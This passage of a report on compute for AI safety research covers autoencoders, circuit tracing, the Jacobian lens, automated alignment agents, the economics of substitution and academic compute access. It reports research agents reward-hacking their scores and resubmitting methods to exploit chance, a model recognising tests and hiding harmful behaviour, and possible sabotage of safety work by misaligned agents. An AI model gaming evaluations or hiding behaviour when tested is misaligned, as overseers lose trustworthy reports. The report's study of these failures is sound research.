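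Safety researchers still have a reason to want large autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an autoencoder generally has to be to give it a feature of its own, and the most dangerous subjects can be rare in ordinary text. They reported a feature for making biological weapons from their largest autoencoder, although the internal-conflict feature came from the smallest. Larger language models also seem to need larger autoencoders. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues needed more features to copy a larger model's activations as well as a smaller one's, so the compute needed rises with each generation of models.

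### Tracing circuits across layers

Features at one layer show what a model is representing, but not how it reaches an answer. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model may first have to identify Texas. In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow such steps by working out which features in earlier layers activate which features in later ones. The method relies on transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, again with only a few active features.

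In 2025, Anthropic published a large study of this kind, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It traced multi-step reasoning, rhyme planning in poetry and circuits shared between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026), a commentary posted on the website Hugging Face. These are small parts of what the model does.

Tracing requires coverage of every layer, and some versions require much more. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A model with 42 layers therefore has 42 × 43 / 2 = 903 combinations of input and output layers, compared with 42 if each layer is treated separately. According to InfoQ (2026), Google had to write specialised software to keep the required compute from growing faster than the number of layers.

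Google did this work for Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025. The release covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, nearly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it trained over 1 trillion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in 2024.

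### Reusing released autoencoders

Once an autoencoder has been trained, anyone with the model can use it with little more compute than the model itself needs. Lieberum and colleagues gave this as their reason for releasing Gemma Scope. They argued that earlier techniques had needed little compute, but that the compute needed to train a full set of autoencoders was keeping researchers outside industry from doing ambitious work. They published the trained parameters under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, along with an online demonstration that people can use without chips of their own.

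Later studies have built on Gemma Scope 2, including *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses it to examine fine-tuning. Researchers can also adapt an existing autoencoder to a new purpose. A Google DeepMind team found that training its autoencoders a little further on chat data made them about as well suited to chat conversations as training new ones from scratch.

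Templeton and colleagues make a similar argument for work within a single company. Training only has to be done once and yields millions of features, and finding the relevant one usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. The benefit lasts as long as people keep studying the same model. Gemma Scope does not fit Gemma 3, so Google had to produce a new collection. Neither collection helps anyone look inside a closed frontier model. That would require the developer's permission or a shared facility for inspecting large models.

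### Do larger autoencoders make better tools?

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported that they were giving fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in this research.

The team had looked for a practical task on which autoencoders could beat simpler methods, and chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a probe needs about 3,600 weights, while an autoencoder with 131,072 features has 940 million parameters.

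Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included harmful requests disguised in ways the detectors had not seen. Because an autoencoder is supposed to isolate meaningful concepts, they expected a detector built on a few features to work better on the new disguises. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activations than on the real ones, so the copy had probably lost some of the relevant information.

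Harmful intent might be a bad test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent it as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. But other researchers had similar trouble. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several uses that looked promising, such as spotting low-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that each apparent advantage disappeared once they had tried hard enough to find a good alternative.

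Newer autoencoder designs copy activations more accurately, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that copying error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The scaling laws of 2024 mostly predict copying error, so they show that more compute will reduce that error, but not that it will make the autoencoder a better tool.

Automatic scores for feature labels have problems. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" still scored well, because the test mostly measured whether the label covered the cases where the feature was active and gave little weight to false matches. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores don't distinguish a trained model from one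 with random weights, which has learned nothing. With more compute, researchers could label far more features and still not know how many of the labels describe something the model learned.

Gao and colleagues were more hopeful in 2024. Many of the features they sampled from GPT-4 did not yet have a single clear meaning, but they thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this. Smith and colleagues doubt that all the flaws are fixable, but admit that it is very hard to tell which ones are. They see real progress in Matryoshka autoencoders, which use a fairly small change to the loss to reduce the number of features that wrongly absorb or combine concepts. They also ask for autoencoders that need much less compute, even if the results are somewhat worse. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has deprioritised basic research on such tools. However, the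 new collection is far larger than the old one and uses Matryoshka training, so the team evidently still expected people to find the tools useful.

The best remaining case for autoencoders is that they don't require researchers to know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that a feature for internal conflict would matter in their test of deception. When they built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find features, they couldn't interpret the probes, most of which also failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. With thousands of examples, Smith and colleagues got the opposite result. Probes therefore look like the better choice for watching for a known danger, and autoencoders for exploring a failure that nobody understands.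 Even for exploration, the advantage can be small. Smith and colleagues used autoencoders to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, but thought they could have found these in other ways with more time.

### A cheaper way to read a model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read a model's activations without training a second network. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. For each layer, they calculate:

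J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

They average over 1,000 prompts and over the effects on the current token and all later ones, which gives one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

For a model like the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this takes 3,584 backward passes per prompt, one for each final activation. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, and two operations per parameter per token in each pass, the total is 3,584 × 1,000 × 100 × 1.8×10¹⁰, or about 6×10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do this for every layer in less than five hours, for about $15. Training an autoencoder for just one layer would take about seven times as much compute.

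The lens has already produced results that matter for safety. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it revealed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the model's answers didn't mention. Sometimes it revealed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed, which gives researchers a possible way around evaluation awareness. In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed "secretly" and "trick". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the work in July, so outsiders have had little time to compare the lens with simpler methods, a comparison that raised problems for autoencoders.

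The lens also misses a lot. In its basic form it only finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model is doing. Their main findings stayed the same when they averaged over different numbers of prompts, so spending more compute on averaging is unlikely to recover what the lens misses.

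## Can compute replace human safety researchers?

The Jacobian lens takes about $15 of chip time for a mid-sized model, but people had to invent it, write the code and work out what the output meant. In many safety projects, that kind of labour costs more than the chips. AI agents can now do some of it, and most of what a company spends on agents goes to compute. In two experiments in 2026, agents did better than human researchers on safety problems that have a numerical score, but many of the hardest safety problems have no such score.

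### How agents turn compute into labour

A research agent reads the notes from earlier attempts, picks an idea, writes a program to test it, runs the program, studies the results and starts again. Its reading and writing use compute for inference, which replaces hours a researcher would have spent. The experiments also need compute, as they would if a person had designed them.

The compute for inference sets the size of the workforce:

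number of agents = compute for running agents / compute per agent

A company that set aside 10,000 chips, each able to run ten agents, could run 100,000 agents. If better software halved the compute each agent needs, the same chips could run twice as many. Automated safety research, in which agents do most of the work, could therefore grow much faster than a field that has to recruit and train people. The agents' output would also depend on other resources, such as chips for their experiments and people to check their results.

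### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may eventually have to train models more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Ideally, the model would learn what they meant instead of copying their mistakes.

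In the experiment, a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled which of two chat answers was better, and the agents had to find a way to train a 4-billion-parameter model without seeing the correct labels. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

score = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it gains 15 of the 20 possible points.

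Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000 in inference and training runs, or $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate in a later study, would earn $16,800. So the agents got a far better score at about the same cost.

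One of their unusual methods, which scored 0.75, kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose labels fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. The agents did best when each began with a different, vague suggestion. Without one, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps made them less effective.

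Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports how two of the methods did on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 might do better at that scale.

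The agents also cheated, or "reward hacked", by raising the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it found. But the agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked, so their best score was partly due to luck. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and the tests on other tasks are a better guide to what the agents achieved.

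### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to fix it in a small open-weight model.

Because of the earlier cheating, the researchers required the agent to write a short paper before each training run describing its method, which it couldn't change once it had seen the results. A separate model read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that made up its score, but never saw the questions. The researchers kept one more benchmark completely hidden.

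On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, while one that closes 60% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

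For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced almost every problem in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also started 30 runs from the human proposals, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

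The work needed very little compute. Inference cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour, so 150 attempts took around 75 chip-hours, or $250 at the H100 price used earlier. The $250 excludes the compute for scoring the models, but running the agents probably cost more than the training runs.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these 39 attempts, although more cheating might have gone undetected if the agents had tried harder to hide it.

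They also tested whether a model could help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on around 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score directly, so this is only weak evidence that it could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

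Most of the paper's caveats are about what the benchmarks leave out. The researchers measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They didn't test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks. Agents also can't raise a score on a problem that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

These agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and detecting them could take many long runs. Extra agents might then spend most of their time waiting for chips.

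### Substitutes and complements

The amount that extra agents can achieve without extra chips depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company might use more compute per researcher to produce the same amount of research. If it uses 2% more, σ is 2. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

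A standard formula for research output is:

output = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, so output is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed.

If σ = 2, then r = 0.5 and output = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3.

If σ = 0.5, then r = −1 and output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

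If labour and compute are substitutes, the extra labour largely makes up for the missing chips, perhaps because researchers plan more carefully and learn more from small experiments. If they are complements, output can at most double, however many agents the company adds.

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
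| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 32 | 2 |

If compute also rose tenfold, output would rise tenfold in every column.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists have studied σ in AI research mostly because of the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better at improving it further, and accelerate progress without more chips. Safety researchers would then have very little time to keep up. If labour and compute are complements, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop the acceleration.

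*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Treating every unit of compute alike, Whitfill and Wu got σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

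They then tried counting experiments instead. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the latest frontier model, the number of experiments they can run depends on research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

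Neither estimate is solid. Together the four companies provided only 27 years of data. Whitfill and Wu had one report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

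Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from estimates for other industries. In US manufacturing, σ, which measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other, is about 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, AI software could progress at most about six times as fast as it does now, even with unlimited labour. Forethought considers any limit below ten times implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. The manufacturing figures also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

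The note also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that frontier experiments grow as fast as algorithms improve. Forethought responds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of frontier experiments the world can run has kept falling. Growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would also suggest that labour can replace some compute.

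Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, ten times the labour gives 2.8 to 3.2 times the output, so a compute bottleneck has little effect at first. A thousand times the labour gives 10 to 32 times the output, so the exact value of σ starts to matter. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

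More recent work hasn't settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include experiment compute, data and human labour among several possible bottlenecks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), which measures what frontier models can do, two of the team say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model from October, mentions that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out.

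### Does safety or capability research gain more?

Companies can use the same agents for safety and capability research. Safety research might gain more from them because it often needs less compute for each result. Suppose σ is 0.5 in both fields, but compute has a weight of 0.1 in safety research and 0.5 in capability research. With ten times the labour and no more chips, capability output rises 1.8 times, as before, while safety output rises about 5.3 times (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10)). A shortage of chips would then hold back capability research while agents kept working on safety.

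Some safety research fits this description. The agents in the August experiment needed only about $250 of training compute per problem, and theory needs almost none. Studies that train many models from scratch are much closer to capability research in how much compute they need.

Jan Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, compared five areas of safety research with five of capability research. He scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning AI could speed the area up more easily. The scores combine his own judgment with ratings from chatbots, so they are imprecise, but they show where the disagreement lies. The safety areas average 8.1 for freedom from compute bottlenecks, while the capability areas average 4.5. Safety averages 3.4 and capability 7.5 for quality of feedback, which is how easily researchers can tell whether an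 idea worked.

Wehner gives these two factors equal weight, so they almost cancel out. Capability research still scores higher, 6.45 to 5.21, because it relies more on routine engineering, companies have more reason to automate it, and he thinks misaligned agents would be more likely to sabotage safety work. But improving the initial training of language models depends so heavily on compute that three of the five safety areas score higher than it does. Alignment theory has the best possible score on compute but comes last overall because it has the worst on feedback.

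A commenter on Wehner's post argued that feedback in capability research will get worse, because testing whether a model can do a month of work may take a month, while many safety tests could stay short. Chen and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. They think the harder alignment failures will take longer to observe and capability researchers will get feedback more easily. Which view is right may depend on which safety problems turn out to matter.

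### Checking the results

Low compute needs don't help much if people can't tell which results are right. Suppose a team's projects each need four days of research and one day of checking. If agents do all the research, the same people can complete five times as many projects. But if errors in the agents' work are harder to find and checking takes three days, the team can complete only about 1.7 times as many as before. Adding agents doesn't raise either limit unless AI systems can also do the checking.

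Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this problem is worse in safety research than in capability research. Researchers can test a model's programming ability directly, but they can't safely give a very capable model power to see whether it would misuse it. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to the real case. Human judgment on such questions can be consistently wrong, and an overconfident answer could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

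The researchers, who work at UK AISI, expect this even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

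Many studies can also share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of missing a real problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is about 6 in a million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all miss the problem when it is wrong, that chance is at least 10%. Agents copied from one model are especially likely to share assumptions. When they do, running more copies produces more studies without making the conclusion much more reliable.

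Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. But they chose a problem with a clear score, and they expect the ideas to become harder to verify if researchers reward agents only for results.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to do research that is hard to score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers would still need a way to tell whether the training had worked. For example, in the April experiment, the best method worked only about half as well on code as on chat answers. The researchers could see this because they had the correct labels. With a model whose work nobody could judge, they might have assumed the method worked equally well on both.

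One test that Bowkis and colleagues propose would give agents research problems that people solved too recently for the results to be in the agents' training data. Researchers could then measure how often the agents reach the right conclusion, and whether non-experts, helped by other AI systems, can catch the agents' mistakes.

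## Can researchers outside the large companies get the compute and models they need?

The training runs in Chen and colleagues' experiment with alignment agents cost about $250 per problem, which many university groups could pay. The 72 models in the data-poisoning study would cost around $590,000. Academics can usually manage small experiments on open-weight models, but few have the chips to train a series of models. Governments, charities and Nvidia now give away some compute for research, but only the companies that own closed frontier models can let researchers study the models' internals.

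### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 50 academic AI researchers about the hardware they could use. The typical respondent had four chips for days at a time, and only 10% could use H100s. Most ran already trained models, fine-tuned them or trained small ones. Another 17% trained models with under a billion parameters from scratch.

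Renting more chips was rarely an option, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Universities tend to buy chips because buying costs less over a chip's lifetime. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. But researchers then have to share what their university owns. One described waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. 41% could not combine several machines for one job. Supplies also varied widely. One American liberal arts college had four graphics cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

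The sample was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with strong feelings about compute may be overrepresented. A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found the same number. It covered 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Among papers with usable data, the median project used four chips. A few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46.

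Four is probably a little low. Only about one paper in six gives the number of chips, and when Hao and colleagues asked first authors, 46% had used more chips than they had reported and 15% had used fewer. Some had left experiments out of the final version. Counting published papers also misses studies that researchers never started because they lacked chips.

The gap with industry is much clearer. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that university labs' share of the models that used the most training compute for their time fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models of any size in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from a university. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025)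 puts the growth of computing clusters at about 18% a year for universities, 43% for national facilities and 78% for industry. At those rates, a university cluster would be 2.3 times as large after five years, and an industrial one 18 times as large.

Newer figures for individual researchers are hard to find. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for what a typical academic can use. Their funding data are more recent and show growth going to departments that were already rich. In the latest year of a survey of US computing departments with doctoral programmes, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while at the 25th percentile it hardly changed. Even the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computing research, doesn't expect to keep up with industry. In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI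 agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, says that NSF "will be priced out of" the very highest end. She wants researchers to have broad access to the level below.

### How far a few chips go

Academics can do more with their chips than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how long it would take to reproduce Pythia-1B, an open-weight language model with 1 billion parameters. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. With ordinary settings, four A100s would need 41 days, but the right combination of known techniques cut this to 18. Some of these make the calculations faster. Others save memory, for example by dividing the model's data among the chips, so that the chips can process more text at once.

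Finding the best combination took only a few hours of testing for each model and type of hardware. The researchers estimated total training time from a few timed steps, so real runs may take somewhat longer.

| Model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

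Some of the safety experiments described earlier fit within these limits. On four H100s, the largest model in Rathi and Radford's filtering study would take less than three days to train. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models would take more than five months, and measuring the effect of filtering requires at least two. The whole data-poisoning series would take five years.

### Is talent scarcer than compute?

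A lack of people or data may hold back most AI researchers more than a lack of compute does. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

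Academics reported using about as many chip-hours as people in industry, but Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the academics may have been using cheaper, slower chips. An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. The result can therefore be consistent with Besiroglu and colleagues' study of 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They found that teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

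The ranking may not hold for safety research in 2026. CSET ran the survey before ChatGPT came out. It collected contact details for about 31,000 people and got 533 full or partial responses. The survey covered all kinds of AI research, including robotics. The respondents who already used the most compute were also the most worried about not having enough, and safety researchers who train series of models would be in that group. People also choose projects to suit their equipment. Someone with four chips may never consider training a large model, and so never reject the idea for lack of compute.

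Still, chips are of little use without people who can run them. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering expertise among the causes of the gap, since splitting a training run across many machines is a specialised job and doctoral students often work alone or in small teams. AI agents could take over some of this work, which would make compute more valuable to a group short of engineers. Agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost little compared with a salary, but a group with its own chips and no cloud budget would have to find the money elsewhere or use a weaker open-weight model as its agent.

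### Programmes that give researchers compute

The main American programme for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners provide compute, data and models to researchers and teachers across the country. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators, and lists advances in AI interpretability, security and trust among the programme's goals. The other goals are scientific discovery, training and wider use of the resources. NSF's announcement doesn't give the number of safety projects or their findings.

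In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR. According to GrantExec's summary of the call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers operations and coordination and can't be spent directly on research or on acquiring infrastructure. The partners still have to supply the chips. Gelles and colleagues mention earlier proposals worth $2.25 billion. NAIRR also has no permanent legal status, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

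A second programme, worth $100 million, will support up to ten regional hubs. Universities, states, companies and donors will pool money for the computers, while NSF pays for coordination and training. Like NAIRR, the hubs are mainly for using AI in science.

Programmes that are open to everyone can still be used unequally. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. CSET warns that providing large-scale compute could widen existing inequalities.

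Other programmes are specifically for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has lent outside researchers time on a cluster of chips since 2023, starting with 256 A100s. Academics whose projects it accepts use the cluster for free. The center publicises papers that used the cluster, but that doesn't show which ones the researchers could have written without it.

UK AISI's Alignment Project has more money, over £27 million, and supported about 60 projects in its first round. The average grant in that round was at most about £450,000. That could pay for one or two researchers for several years, or for several models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, but probably not both. The first round is too recent to judge by its results.

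The largest offer came in October 2026, when Nvidia pledged compute worth $50 million a year for five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider UK safety and security community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new labs, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Researchers will get access through cloud companies in the UK. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that scrutiny of AI safety had intensified after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

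At $3.39 per H100-hour, $50 million buys 14.7 million hours, or about 1,700 H100s running all year. At $5.97 it buys fewer than 1,000, and Nvidia could have valued the donation differently, which would change the number. At the lower price, 100 teams sharing the chips equally would have about 17 each. In a year, each team could train nine models like O'Brien and colleagues', but would have slightly too little compute for the data-poisoning series. OpenAI had about a thousand times as many as 1,700 H100s at the end of 2025.

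The pledge could greatly expand what UK academics can do, though some people may not consider all of the work safety research. BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people, and SOFAIR is exploring new open-source AI designs. Both could make AI more capable as well as safer.

### What different kinds of access allow

Outside researchers can't read the activations of a closed model, even if they have plenty of compute. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what outsiders can learn with different kinds of access. Someone with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a model and look at its outputs. With "white-box" access, they can also examine and change its inner workings. Outsiders may also need "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

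Most people use closed models through an API, which lets their programs send prompts to a model on the company's computers. Some companies also show how likely the model was to choose each word or offer fine-tuning as a service.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API | Ask questions, test agents, sometimes fine-tune through the company | Activations, parameters, training data |
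| Open weights | Record and change activations, fine-tune freely, remove safeguards | Training data, intermediate versions, closed frontier models |
| Internal access | Do all of this with a closed model, and possibly study its training | Whatever the company withholds |

An API is enough to measure what a frontier model does. Betley and colleagues also discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But they couldn't look for the cause inside GPT-4o, so researchers have studied the mechanism in open-weight models, assuming it works similarly in closed ones.

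Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can easily miss problems. Even if a thousand prompts produce no harmful answer, a better one might. A researcher who has the parameters can search for such prompts far more efficiently, by calculating which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its refusals normally hide. Activations can also show that a model has recognised a test, as the Jacobian lens showed with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

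Open weights give outsiders most of these abilities, which helps explain why Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. But companies decide what to release, and their choices influence what academics study. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Few developers publish the training data along with the weights. Without the data, a researcher can show that a model has a flaw but may be unable to find its source.

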